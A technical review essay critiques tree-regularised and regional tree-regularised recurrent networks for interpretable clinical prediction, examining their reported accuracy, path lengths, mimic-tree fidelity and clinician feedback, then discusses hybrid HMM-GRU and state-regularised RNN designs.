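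This task produced the three-test tree described earlier, which answers yes when input 0 is on, input 3 is on and input 4 is off. That rule is close to the one that generated the data but not identical, although Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues write in the 2021 journal version that the tree "recovers the true generative process". Input 3 is on only half the time in the first state, so the tree misses half of the true positives. The second state can also produce this pattern, so some of the tree's positive answers are wrong. With the published probabilities, about 77% of them would be correct in the long run.

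A network with a memory could do better, because the first state persists to the next step with probability 0.7, so earlier inputs carry information about it. But every endpoint of the printed tree contains only one kind of prediction, so the tree matches the network on all 5,000 steps. Taken at face value, this means the GRU made its yes-or-no decisions from the current step alone, without using its memory. The penalty may not be the cause, since the tree printed for a much weaker penalty (λ = 1) also matches its network perfectly.

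### Accuracy against tree size

The table below gives the AUC and then the reported path length for some of the models in the 2017 appendix. The large GRUs have 20 hidden-state entries for signal-and-noise, 75 for TIMIT and 100 for sepsis. For sepsis, the path lengths are summed over all five outcomes, but the AUC is for ventilation only. The path length for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, presumably comes from a mimic tree fitted to its predictions.

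| Model | Signal-and-noise | TIMIT | Sepsis (ventilation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large GRU, no penalty | 0.934 / 37.1 | 0.962 / 69.0 | 0.878 / 94.2 |
| Large GRU, moderate penalty | 0.944 / 22.5 (λ = 7,000) | 0.929 / 46.7 (λ = 10) | 0.881 / 61.0 (λ = 70) |
| Large GRU, strong penalty | 0.906 / 9.1 (λ = 9,000) | 0.900 / 28.4 (λ = 500) | 0.834 / 48.2 (λ = 2,000) |
| Large GRU, very strong penalty | 0.828 / 3.4 (λ = 10,000) | 0.747 / 22.7 (λ = 800) | 0.675 / 26.1 (λ = 5,000) |
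| GRU with 5 hidden entries, no penalty | 0.948 / 26.3 | 0.945 / 49.3 | 0.880 / 45.4 |
| Standalone tree | 0.921 / 29.4 | 0.867 / 59.2 | 0.851 / 76.2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.918 / 17.3 | 0.775 / 23.5 | 0.824 / 32.5 |

Users can choose λ from results like these by setting a limit on the size of tree they can work with, then taking the network with the highest AUC below that limit. Someone who could accept a path length of 30 on TIMIT would choose λ = 500 and lose 0.06 of AUC. With a limit of 25, they would choose λ = 800 and lose more than 0.2. The setting λ = 700 just misses that limit, with an AUC of 0.863 and a path length of 25.1. Because AUC can fall sharply over a small range of λ, users should try many values where it begins to fall. They should choose using validation data, because picking the best of a dozen test results overstates how well that network performs.

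The results are also noisy. Wu and colleagues started the networks for different λ from the same random seed, and the tables seem to show one run for each. On sepsis, λ = 70 gave a higher AUC than λ = 20 for all five outcomes and a shorter path length, although a stronger penalty should not normally improve both. On HIV, the path length was 91.0 at λ = 0.01 but 67.2 with no penalty. Several runs at each setting would show how much of the variation between settings is due to chance.

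The tree penalty fares worst when compared with simply using a smaller network. On sepsis, an unpenalised GRU with 5 hidden units beat the 100-unit GRU at λ = 2,000 on every outcome, and its reported path length was slightly shorter. It has 645 parameters and needs no path-length estimator. On TIMIT, the 5-unit GRU scored 0.945 at a path length of 49.3, while the 75-unit GRU at λ = 5 scored 0.930 at 55.8. The published plots leave out this alternative, comparing the tree penalty only with L1 and L2 penalties on large networks.

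Shrinking the network shortens the tree's paths, but a network that is too small predicts poorly. On sepsis, a GRU with one hidden unit had a path length of 31.8, but its AUC for ventilation was 0.476, slightly worse than chance. The penalty is more useful when the tree must be smaller than shrinking the network can make it. TIMIT is the best example, because a penalised model reached an AUC of 0.900 at a path length of 28.4, and no unpenalised model in the table comes near that. On sepsis, even this advantage is doubtful, because logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.824 at a path length of 32.5, while the nearest penalised network scored only 0.675 at 26.1.

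On the hospital data, the tree-penalised networks predicted most outcomes better than standalone trees did. At λ = 2,000, the sepsis network did better than the standalone tree on four of five outcomes, and its mimic trees were smaller. The exception was ventilation, where the network's AUC was 0.834 and the tree's was 0.851. On HIV, the 100-entry GRU at λ = 300 beat the standalone tree on all four outcomes in the table, with a path length of 54.1 against 62.2. Its AUC for dangerously low CD4 counts was 0.726, compared with 0.594 for the tree. The penalty lowered the GRU's AUC by 0.05 for treatment success, raised it by 0.03 for CD4 counts, and changed it by less than 0.01 for mortality and adherence.

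Whether the penalty sacrifices predictive power depends on the comparison. Wu and colleagues report that, when the trees were small, tree-penalised networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than L1- and L2-penalised ones on sepsis and TIMIT, and that the same pattern held on the synthetic task. It is fair to say that the penalty preserves the predictive power of an unpenalised network on the signal-and-noise task down to a path length of 22.5, and roughly fair for HIV at λ = 300. That claim is wrong for TIMIT at any tree size they call easy to simulate, which means a path length of 25 or less. The unpenalised sepsis network already meets that limit, with an average path length of 19 per outcome.

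### The reported path lengths do not match the printed trees

The path lengths in these tables are hard to accept as numbers of tests. The table for the synthetic task lists average path lengths of up to 37, but a tree that uses only the 14 yes-or-no inputs of one step needs at most 14 tests on any path, because testing the same input twice gives no new information.

The sepsis trees show a similar mismatch. The journal version prints the trees for four of the five outcomes at λ = 2,000, with the number of patient-hours at each split. Those counts give APLs of 1.8 for ventilation, 3.1 for death in hospital, 2.3 for death within 90 days and 1.2 for maximum vasopressor dose, which total 8.4. The appendix gives a total of 48.2 for all five at the same λ and network size, so the missing tree would need an APL of about 40.

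One possible explanation is that the tables report node counts, since the appendix uses "node count" as another name for average path length. Another is that the printed trees come from different runs or settings. Either way, readers can probably still use the column to rank the models within one table, but not to work out how many tests a doctor should expect. Anyone who relies on a published path length should recompute it from the tree.

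### AUC describes the network and APL describes the tree

Each point on these plots shows the network's AUC and the mimic tree's APL. A point at 0.90 and 28 therefore means that the network has an AUC of 0.90 and the tree uses an average of 28 tests per prediction. The tree's own AUC may be much lower, depending on its fidelity to the network.

Wu and colleagues report fidelity for networks with 50 hidden entries on the real data and 20 on the synthetic task, but do not give λ. The appendix results for penalised networks on the real data come from networks with 75 or 100 hidden entries. So no single penalised network for sepsis, HIV or speech has a published AUC, APL and fidelity.

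The last column of the next table shows how often a tree with no tests would agree with the network by always giving the network's more common answer. These shares come from the counts printed on the trees. The counts describe training data and mostly networks of other sizes, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Outcome | Reported fidelity | Agreement of a tree with no tests |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-and-noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |
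| Sepsis: death in hospital | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Sepsis: death within 90 days | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis: ventilation | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis: median vasopressor dose | 0.92 | – |
| Sepsis: maximum vasopressor dose | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| HIV: low CD4 count | 0.84 | – |
| HIV: treatment success | 0.88 | – |
| HIV: mortality | 0.93 | – |
| HIV: poor adherence | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| HIV: onset of AIDS | 0.93 | – |
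| TIMIT: stop sounds | 0.85 | – |

The lowest fidelity in the table, 0.81 for death in hospital, is better evidence that the mimic tree follows the network than the 0.93 for maximum vasopressor dose. A tree that always gave the same answer would agree with the network on death in hospital only 65% of the time, so the mimic tree has captured part of what separates the network's two answers. For vasopressor dose, always giving the same answer might do better than the mimic tree. For ventilation, the mimic tree improves on a fixed answer by only five percentage points.

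Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model says yes, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose the network predicts yes for 10 of 100 patients. A tree that always predicts no agrees with the network on 90, but chance would also produce 90, so kappa is 0. A second tree predicts yes for 10 patients, 5 of whom are among the network's 10. It also agrees with the network on 90, but chance would produce only 82, so kappa is 0.44. Both trees have a fidelity of 0.90, but only the second gives any information about when the network predicts yes. A report on a mimic tree should therefore include kappa, or at least the share of the network's positive predictions that the tree reproduces.

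It should also include the tree's own AUC. Wu and colleagues measured this in a later experiment on vasopressor use, with a feedforward network. Mid-sized mimic trees predicted better than trees of similar size trained directly on the labels. This suggests that if the mimic tree predicts nearly as well as the network, a hospital could use the tree alone and treat the network as a way of training it. The tree's fidelity to the network would then no longer matter, because the tree itself would make the predictions.

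### When the network and the tree disagree

Wu and colleagues write that a fidelity of 1 is "in some sense" undesirable, because they hope the network will do something more complicated on examples that a small tree handles badly. They add that a user can run both models and take more care when the answers differ.

The check is easy to run, but it would produce frequent warnings. Adding up the disagreement rates for the five sepsis outcomes gives 0.56 disagreements per patient-hour, or about 13 warnings per patient per day. If the network is using its extra complexity well, the doctor most needs an explanation in these cases, and the tree cannot provide one. The argument also depends on evidence that the network is usually right when the two disagree, which the published fidelity figures do not provide.

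People concerned with AI safety have disagreed about whether 85–90% agreement between the tree and the network is enough. Sceptics object that the tree can't help find the cause of a bad decision if that decision is among the 10–15% it does not reproduce. Defenders reply that nobody has to understand the network through the tree. They see the tree only as a means of applying the penalty, which pushes the network towards behaviour that is easier to inspect.

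The defence is reasonable as a research aim, but these experiments do not test it. They measure the size of a tree that copies the network's decisions, and a network can reach simple decisions through complicated internal calculations. Nobody checked whether the penalised GRUs were easier to inspect in any other way. The sceptics' worry is also more serious for rare failures, because average fidelity can hide them. If a network behaves dangerously in one hour out of 1,000, a tree that matches it in every other hour still has a fidelity of 0.999. Agreement of 90% may be enough for a rough picture of typical behaviour, but it cannot rule out a rare fault.

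### Stability across training runs

If retraining a network produces a different tree, it is hard to know which tree to believe. Wu and colleagues trained ten networks on the synthetic task from different random starting weights, and seven produced trees with exactly the same structure. They give the penalty strength as λ = 7,000 in the text but 1,000 in the figure. For sepsis, they say that trees from repeated runs were nearly identical but give no count.

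Wu and colleagues describe the other three synthetic trees as similar, with the same features and some extra branches. This is true of two of them, but the third, as printed in the journal version, begins with input 13 and also tests inputs 1, 3 and 12. Inputs 12 and 13 are pure noise, and only input 3 appears in the common tree. This network predicted a positive label on 99 of 5,000 steps, compared with 587 for the seven that agreed. So one run in ten learned a substantially different and probably much worse rule.

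With a very weak penalty (λ = 0.01), the trees varied far more, but the networks' predictions varied too. The three printed examples predicted yes on 1,457, 1,851 and 4,012 of the 5,000 steps, although the true rule gives a yes on only about 15% of steps in the long run. Networks with such different predictions will naturally have different trees. A fairer comparison would use runs with similar AUC at each penalty strength, especially since a penalty strong enough to remove every test from the tree would produce the same empty tree in all ten runs.

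### What the clinicians said

Wu and colleagues showed the sepsis trees for λ = 2,000 to a specialist in sepsis treatment. He said the trees helped him understand what the network might be doing, and so decide whether to trust it. He thought it sensible that the ventilation tree used breathing rate, carbon dioxide, blood oxygen and the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving, since all four reflect how well a patient is breathing.

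Oddly, the tree for death in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for other young patients with organ failure. Wu and colleagues report that this led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data, and they present it as an insight that a simple ranking of inputs could not have provided.

A more mundane explanation is that the "on" and "off" labels in the printed figure are swapped. As printed in the journal version, the tree predicts death for patients under 64 with low blood urea and enough platelets, and survival for everyone over 64 with raised blood urea, a sign of kidney trouble. Swapping the labels back gives the pattern a doctor would expect. The ventilation tree has the same problem, because it predicts that no patient with clearly reduced consciousness will be ventilated. This is an inference from the figure, and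 it doesn't explain why, with the labels swapped back, the network would predict death in hospital in 65% of patient-hours but death within 90 days in only 6%.

If the specialist saw the labels as printed, he called the ventilation tree's inputs sensible even though its answers were reversed, and the paper records no objection from him. Plausible inputs can make a tree convincing even when the rule that uses them is wrong. It would have been a better test to ask him to work out the tree's answer for a few patients, since that would have made a reversed label obvious.

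The HIV tree for poor adherence relied mainly on the viral load at the start of treatment and the number of earlier treatments. The group's clinical collaborators confirmed that both are useful predictors. Wu and colleagues suggest that patients with a high initial viral load tend to have disease that progresses faster and to need more drugs, which are harder to take as directed.

Wu and colleagues consulted specialists about the trees but ran no controlled study. They did not compare clinicians who had the trees with clinicians who did not, or measure how often a clinician could predict the network's output for a new patient. The specialists' comments show that they could read the trees and form opinions about them, but are weak evidence that the trees improved decisions.

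### Later tests

Most of the later tests seem to come from the same group, and independent replications are hard to find. Recent work on language models also uses the phrase "tree regularisation", but to mean encouraging a model to follow the grammatical structure of sentences.

The group's later results were less favourable to a single tree. Wu and colleagues returned to the intensive-care data with partly different outcomes, including sedation and kidney support, and trained networks three times at each of 20 penalty strengths. Few of the networks trained with the single-tree penalty combined a small tree with a good AUC. For some outcomes, the results stayed close to the unpenalised network's, and for others the penalty produced low accuracy and long decision paths. The group's 2020 paper, *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, warns that expecting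 one tree to predict well for all inputs could lead to "neither interpretable nor performant optima", and proposes a separate tree for each of several predefined groups of inputs.

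## One small tree for each group of inputs

A single mimic tree becomes large when different kinds of patient need different rules. Suppose a network relies mostly on breathing rate for patients recovering from heart surgery and mostly on level of consciousness for patients in a medical ward. A single tree has to separate the two groups before applying the right rule, which may take many tests on vital signs if the ward is not among its inputs. A strong penalty removes those tests, and the network ends up applying one crude rule to everyone.

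*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) proposes dividing the inputs into groups before training, ideally with the help of experts. Each input belongs to exactly one group, which the papers call a region. All groups share a single network, but each has its own mimic tree, and training penalises the tree with the longest average path length (APL).

### Between one tree and one explanation per patient

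Many post hoc methods fit a simple model around a single input. Wu and colleagues object that a doctor can't tell whether such an explanation also holds for a slightly different patient. A group's tree covers every patient in the group, so a doctor knows which patients it applies to.

A two-dimensional task whose true boundary changes at $x = 0.4$ illustrates the difference. The model trained with the single-tree penalty missed the change. Very small groups, meant to imitate local explanations, gave neighbouring points quite different rules. With two groups divided at 0.4, the model recovered the true boundary.

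Wu and colleagues treat a single group for all examples as the global extreme and one group per example as the local extreme. Taken literally, the local extreme has no penalty, because a tree fitted to one example needs no tests. Small groups have a milder form of this problem. If the minimum leaf size is 100, the routine cannot split a group of fewer than 200 examples, so that group's APL is zero however complicated the network's behaviour is within it.

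### Why the penalty uses the longest path

If the penalty for several trees is the sum of their average path lengths (APLs), training can give everyone in a small group the same answer. Suppose one group has 50 patients and a one-test tree, while another has 5,000 patients and a tree with an APL of 6. Removing the small group's only test lowers the sum by 1, as much as reducing the large group's APL from 6 to 5. But removing the test may raise the prediction loss much less, because it affects so few patients. Wu and colleagues saw this problem on a toy task with two groups, where one group ended up with a constant answer from each of two starting points.

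They therefore penalise only the maximum:

$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(\theta) = \max_{r}\,\Omega_r(\theta)$$

Here $\Omega_r(\theta)$ is the APL of group $r$'s tree. Removing the small group's test no longer lowers the penalty, which depends only on the group whose APL is 6. But the small group's tree could grow from one test to almost six without raising the penalty.

The papers misleadingly call this an "L0" penalty. A maximum is usually the L-infinity norm, while L0 counts nonzero entries. Implementing L0 literally would penalise the number of groups whose trees contain any tests, and so reward the collapse that the method is meant to prevent.

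### Sparsemax

A plain maximum is hard to train with because only the longest tree affects the gradient. Shortening that tree can lengthen another, and the next update may reverse the change. Wu and colleagues observed both this oscillation and slow learning. They also tried softmax, which gives every group some weight, but it still pushed easy groups towards constant answers.

Their solution was sparsemax, a 2016 method by Martins and Astudillo that produces weights adding up to 1 but sets some of them to exactly zero. For path lengths of 6, 5.5 and 2, it works as follows:

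1. Sort the lengths from longest to shortest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which 1 plus $k$ times the $k$-th length exceeds the sum of the first $k$ lengths. For $k=2$, 12 exceeds 11.5. For $k=3$, 7 does not exceed 13.5. So $k$ is 2.
3. Add the first $k$ lengths, subtract 1 and divide by $k$. This gives a threshold of (11.5 − 1)/2 = 5.25.
4. Subtract the threshold from each length and replace negative results with zero. The weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

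Multiplying the lengths by these weights gives a penalty of 5.875, close to the maximum of 6. The penalty pushes the network to become simpler on both complicated groups, but not on the easy one. Any group whose APL is at least one test below the longest has a weight of zero. When a network predicts several outcomes, adding up their path lengths tends to widen the gaps between groups, so sparsemax behaves more like a plain maximum.

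The algorithm printed in the 2019 preprint sorts the lengths in the wrong direction, so implementing it as printed would give "weights" of 1.83, 1.33 and 0 in this example. Separately, if the penalty is the weighted sum and the code also differentiates through the weights, training can lower the penalty by lengthening a tree. For example, when the lengths are 6, 5.2 and 2, increasing the second to 5.5 lowers the penalty from 5.92 to 5.875. Holding the weights fixed during each update avoids this.

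### Keeping several estimators accurate

Each group needs its own path-length estimator. A small change to the network can greatly change one group's tree while barely affecting the others. Wu and colleagues found that the estimators often failed and that repeated runs reached different solutions. They retrained the estimators frequently, for example every 50 updates, and made several changes to stabilise training.

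One change was to create extra training pairs by mixing recent sets of weights, for example 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third. These mixtures lie in the convex hull of the recent weights, the region between them. Wu and colleagues drew the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1, and computed the true APL of each mixture. They also fixed the random seed of the tree-fitting routine. The table gives the estimators' errors over 500 epochs.

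| Training of the estimators | Mean squared error | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Without mixtures | 0.069 | 0.987 |
| With mixtures | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| Random seed not fixed | 0.116 | 1.731 |
| Random seed fixed | 0.024 | 0.371 |

A mean squared error of 0.015 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.12 tests. But the mixtures add no new directions to those already covered by the recent weights, and the network's next update will usually fall outside the convex hull of those weights. With 100 recent sets of weights and all proportions equally likely, the mixtures spread only about a tenth as far from the average as the original weights do, so a Dirichlet setting that favours a few sets at a time would cover more of the hull.

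Different trees can give identical answers, because a branch whose endpoints all give the same answer adds tests without changing any decision. Networks that make the same decisions could therefore have different path lengths. Pruning removes these branches, which gives the estimator a more consistent target. A low learning rate also helps by avoiding thrashing.

Wu and colleagues show what happens without these measures on a synthetic task with 25 groups. Without the mixtures, the network reached the same solution as with no penalty. Without pruning and fixed seeds, its boundaries were oddly shaped, and with a large learning rate, the network gave a trivial answer. These are single illustrations, but they suggest the measures are essential when there are many groups.

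### The five-rectangles test

In the main synthetic test, five rectangles stood side by side, each 1 wide and 0.5 high. The first three were centred at a height of 0.4 and the other two at 0.6. Each rectangle's strip of the plane was one group. The network had to learn the rectangles' outline from 250 training points, 5% of them with flipped labels, and Wu and colleagues tested it on a dense set of points with no flipped labels.

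| Penalty | Test accuracy | Path length, averaged over groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 17.9 |
| L2 | 0.855 | 16.1 |
| Single tree | 0.845 | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum of lengths | 0.917 | 10.1 |
| Regional, sparsemax | 0.931 | 8.2 |

Most of the accuracy gain over the single-tree penalty came from using groups. Accuracy rose by 0.071 with the summed penalty and by another 0.014 with sparsemax. However, the regional networks were more complicated than the one trained with the single-tree penalty.

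A single small tree could represent the rule in this experiment with at most three tests, by checking whether a point lies in the first three strips and then checking the rectangle's lower and upper edges. The experiment therefore does not show that a single small tree is inadequate. Wu and colleagues concede that the single-tree penalty might have found this structure with very careful tuning. The groups helped because they gave the training procedure information about where the rule might change. Even with this information, the final trees were much longer than the two tests that each strip requires.

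### Results on public datasets

Wu and colleagues next used four datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, covering responses to a bank's marketing, signals from a gamma-ray telescope, personal income and wine quality. The datasets have between 4,898 and 48,842 examples. They divided each dataset into five groups using k-means, an algorithm that clusters similar examples, rather than having an expert choose the groups.

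The experiments measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. Across three runs at each of 20 penalty strengths, regional networks had the highest F1 when the trees were small. This meant path lengths of 3–6 for the bank data, 4–7 for the telescope data, 5–8 for income and 3–4 for wine. Regional networks also scored higher than separate decision trees trained on each group's true labels, though the scores converged under strong penalties.

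The bank result is less impressive than it sounds, because the plotted F1 scores reach only about 0.2. A model that predicted that every customer would subscribe would score 0.2 if one customer in nine had subscribed.

The k-means groups also make the trees harder to use. To find the right tree, a person must first compare an example's features with five cluster centres, and the APL doesn't include this step. Grouping by hospital ward is much easier to use, because the doctor already knows which ward the patient is in.

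In this experiment, Wu and colleagues also tested a penalty on the number of nodes in a single tree. This penalty did worse than the penalties on path length, and strengthening it tended to take the network straight from a complicated solution to a trivial one. They add that node counts vary more than path lengths, which makes them harder to estimate.

### Results on hospital data

For the intensive-care data, physicians suggested grouping inputs either by three ranges of the SOFA score, which rates organ failure, or by five types of care unit. Under both groupings, regional networks predicted vasopressor use, sedation, ventilation and kidney support better than the alternatives over some range of small tree sizes.

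The printed ventilation trees differ between groups. For patients with high SOFA scores, a single test of consciousness matches the network's prediction on all 11,903 examples, with ventilation predicted when consciousness is reduced. The single ventilation tree printed for the GRU predicts the opposite, which supports the suspicion that its labels were swapped.

For patients with low SOFA scores, the tree predicts ventilation only if they are receiving almost exactly 40% oxygen and their blood oxygen saturation is above 97.8%. High saturation is an unusual reason to ventilate a patient. The network may be detecting patients who are already on a ventilator, and the 40% may be a machine setting or a value filled in for missing data. A doctor could notice this rule in the tree and check the records for an explanation.

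The average fidelity of the regional trees was 0.876 for wine, 0.897 for HIV, 0.900 for intensive care and 0.910 for income. These figures need the same correction for one-sided predictions as before, and the correction matters more here because some of the fidelity comes from the groups rather than the trees. Across the low and high SOFA groups, one constant answer for ventilation would match the network 53% of the time, but a separate constant answer for each group would match it 77% of the time without testing any readings.

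For HIV, medical experts suggested four groups based on the patient's CD4 cell count at the start of treatment. Wu and colleagues report more accurate predictions and simpler explanations across the outcomes, although every method's AUC for the onset of AIDS was below about 0.6. One of the printed mortality trees, apparently for patients with mid-range immunity, makes the same prediction at every endpoint. It matches the network on 86% of examples, as would a tree with no tests, and the pruning described above should have removed all its branches.

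### What the physicians asked for

An intensive-care specialist looked at nine trees, one for each combination of SOFA group and outcome. He found the groups useful because they matched how he already thought about patients, and he confirmed that consciousness should be a key factor in ventilation. He also asked whether oxygen could appear higher in the ventilation tree, to see its effect more clearly. The penalty can't ensure this, because it favours short paths, not a helpful order of tests. Someone could force oxygen to the top when fitting the final tree, but the tree might then be longer.

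He also noticed that the sedation and ventilation trees were similar, and suggested forming groups by both SOFA score and ventilation status. That would work for predicting sedation, but for predicting ventilation, the groups would be defined partly by the outcome being predicted, unless the status came from an earlier hour.

An HIV specialist could follow the trees' logic and confirmed the link they showed between viral load and death. He noted that the mortality trees contained more drugs for patients with weaker immunity, which fits the more aggressive treatment such patients need. Like the consultations about the single trees, this was not a controlled test.

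### Running time

On the sepsis data, an epoch took 2.4 seconds with an L2 penalty, 5.9 with a single-tree penalty and 6.6 with a regional one. These times exclude updating the estimators. Sampling 1,000 mixtures, computing their path lengths and training the estimator took another 21.4 seconds for a single tree and 39.9 for five groups.

Regional training takes about 46 seconds per epoch if the estimators are updated once per epoch, which is 19 times as long as training with L2. Wu and colleagues conclude that the regional method does not require much computation. That is fair compared with the single-tree penalty, since using five groups less than doubles the computation. When there are many groups, they suggest updating only some groups' estimators each time.

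### Recurrent networks and the choice of groups

None of these results clearly comes from a recurrent network. The UCI experiments used six-layer feedforward networks, and the five-rectangles task has no sequences. A plot of the intensive-care results labels the networks as feedforward. Wu and colleagues do not say which type of network they used in the regional HIV experiment, but it was probably feedforward too. Their GRU experiments all used the single-tree penalty. The formula extends trivially to sequence models, as they say, but the estimators were already fragile on simpler networks.

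With a recurrent network, grouping patients by SOFA score also creates a new problem, because the score can change during a stay. The patient would then move from one tree to another, and the explanation could change abruptly even if the network's probability had hardly changed. Groups based on the ward or on the CD4 count at the start of treatment would be more stable.

Groups could also reflect a patient's past, even if each tree sees only the current hour. If one group contained patients whose oxygen had been low in the previous six hours, two patients with identical current readings could be assigned to different trees and get different predictions. Such groups would capture only the part of the network's memory that the experts thought to include, and the approach would need testing on a GRU.

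The choice of groups therefore affects both the network and the explanation. Each tree can be short and accurate if the groups match the places where the best rule changes. Otherwise, every tree has to represent several rules, and there are more trees to read. Five outcomes and five care units already require 25 trees. A useful control is to train with random groups of the same sizes. If the experts' groups give no better accuracy or fidelity than random groups at the same APL, the experts' knowledge does not explain why the method works.

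## Sequence models with interpretable parts built in

Even a small mimic tree is separate from the network that makes the predictions. Other designs build a readable part into the sequence model itself, so that a person can directly inspect what produces at least part of each prediction. One design adds a simple model that does some of the predicting, another restricts the network's memory to a few states, and a third replaces the network with a tree that has a memory. All three still contain something hard to read, and the evidence for the most readable designs comes mainly from synthetic tasks.

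### A hidden Markov model corrected by a GRU

Hidden Markov models (HMMs), the kind of process that generated the synthetic data, can also make predictions. One table gives the probability of a patient moving from each hidden state to every other, and another gives the probability of each reading in each state. Because the states are hidden, the model keeps a probability for each one, together called the belief, and updates them each hour.

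Suppose there are two states, "stable" and "failing", and the current belief in "failing" is 0.2. If stable patients start failing with probability 0.1 and failing patients keep failing with probability 0.9, the belief for the next hour is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. A low oxygen reading, four times as likely in a failing patient as in a stable one, then raises the belief to about 0.58. A weight for each state turns the belief into a prediction. The belief is the model's entire memory, and with two states a doctor could follow it by hand. But the learned states don't come with names, so someone has to look at the patients in each one to work out what it means.

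In 2016, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez combined a hidden Markov model (HMM) with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with a second memory, the cell state, alongside its hidden state. They fed the HMM's state probabilities into the LSTM's output layer so that the LSTM could fill in where the HMM predicted badly.

Wu and colleagues built a similar hybrid, the GRU-HMM, in which a GRU learns to correct the HMM's errors. They applied the tree penalty only to the GRU's output. As the penalty grows, the corrections become simpler and the predictions depend more on the HMM, so accuracy falls towards that of the HMM alone. The accuracy of a penalised GRU without an HMM falls towards chance.

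For ventilation, they report that the hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 at an average path length (APL) of 28, while a GRU alone with the same number of states needed 60. Both path lengths appear to be totals over the five sepsis outcomes. A smaller unpenalised GRU, with 5 hidden entries, reached the same AUC at 45, so the hybrid's advantage over the best alternative is about half as large as in the reported comparison.

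The hybrid's advantage is clearer on the TIMIT speech data. Judging by its parameter count, the hybrid in this table has 25 HMM states and 50 GRU entries.

| Model on TIMIT | AUC | Reported path length | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised GRU, λ = 6,000 | 0.544 | 11.1 | 23,100 |
| Hybrid, λ = 7,000 | 0.929 | 10.1 (GRU part only) | 13,625 |
| Hybrid, λ = 10,000 | 0.9125 | 0 (GRU part only) | 13,625 |
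| HMM with 25 states | 0.913 | 57.6 | 1,975 |
| HMM with 75 states | 0.925 | 71.5 | 9,675 |
| GRU with 1 hidden entry | 0.917 | 42.6 | 86 |

At λ = 10,000, the GRU part needs no tests and the hybrid predicts almost exactly as well as a separate 25-state HMM. The GRU's corrections at λ = 7,000 therefore add less than 0.02 AUC, and a 75-state HMM achieves most of that gain without a GRU. A GRU with a single hidden entry also predicts slightly better than the 25-state HMM. Its memory is one number, which a person could plot over a whole recording.

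The hybrid's HIV results are less reliable. At each of five penalty strengths, its AUC for low CD4 counts matches its AUC for sepsis ventilation to every printed digit. This is probably a copying error, so the apparent rise in AUC from 0.79 without the penalty to 0.88 with it can't be trusted.

### What the hybrid's path length leaves out

The path length of 10.1 does not include any of the HMM's calculations. When Wu and colleagues fitted a mimic tree to a 25-state HMM on its own, the tree's path length was 57.6, compared with 62.1 for a GRU with 25 hidden entries, so by this measure the HMM is hardly simpler than the GRU.

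They leave it out because a person can inspect each state as a cluster of similar time steps. This is reasonable for an HMM with five states, which has 25 transition probabilities. The sepsis hybrid has 50 states and 2,500 transition probabilities, and it uses all of them every hour to update its belief about the current state. A doctor could study the states one at a time but could not simulate a prediction.

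The tree also describes only the GRU's correction. If the HMM's belief counts towards ventilation and the correction counts against it, the tree shows the direction of the correction but not which of the two is larger. To explain the final decision, a doctor would need the size of both contributions. Wu and colleagues report fidelity only for ordinary GRUs, so it is unknown how well the hybrid's trees match its corrections.

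### Networks with a finite set of states

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, restrict the network's memory instead. They add a set of $k$ learned reference points, called centroids, to an ordinary recurrent network. At each step, the network first computes a proposed hidden state $u_t$ in the usual way. It then compares the proposal with every centroid $s_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

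$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t\cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(u_t\cdot s_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest-scoring centroid. If three centroids score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $\tau = 1$, but the first centroid's probability is above 0.9999 at $\tau = 0.1$. In the stochastic version, the network draws one centroid at random with these probabilities and uses it as the new hidden state. Gradients cannot pass through a random draw, so most of the experiments use the weighted average $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i$ instead.

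A network that always moves to a centroid behaves like a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them after each input symbol. Wang and Niepert prove that a GRU with random draws is equivalent to a probabilistic automaton, and that it becomes a deterministic one as $\tau$ approaches zero. They extract the automaton by running the trained network on many sequences and recording the most probable centroid after each symbol. For each pair of state and symbol, they keep the most frequent next state.

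They tested this on the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules for deciding which strings of 0s and 1s to accept. They first trained ordinary GRUs and continued only with the five grammars that a GRU learned perfectly within an hour. With 50 centroids available, the state-regularised GRU used only as many as each grammar required, and the extracted automaton was correct and as small as possible for all five. This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a fidelity score, because the automaton describes the network's transitions as well as its answers. But the problems were easy, and the method was most likely to fail on the two grammars they left out.

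At $\tau = 1$, the weighted average can fall anywhere between the centroids, so the automaton is exact only if the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they were on these grammars. On other data, counting the observed transitions that the extraction step discards would be a useful check.

A different problem arises when a task needs longer-range memory, because the network can store information outside the hidden states used to build the automaton. Wang and Niepert trained LSTMs to recognise balanced parentheses nested up to five deep, then tested them at depths of 10 to 20. On the larger dataset, the ordinary LSTM made errors on 33.4% of sequences, while a state-regularised LSTM whose gates could also read the cell state made errors on 0.1%. But the regularised network used only two main hidden states, "accept" and "reject", and counted the open parentheses in its cell state. The theorems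 don't cover networks with a cell state, and an automaton built from the two hidden states would leave out the counting. In the example Wang and Niepert plot, a person can read the count from a single entry of the cell state, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

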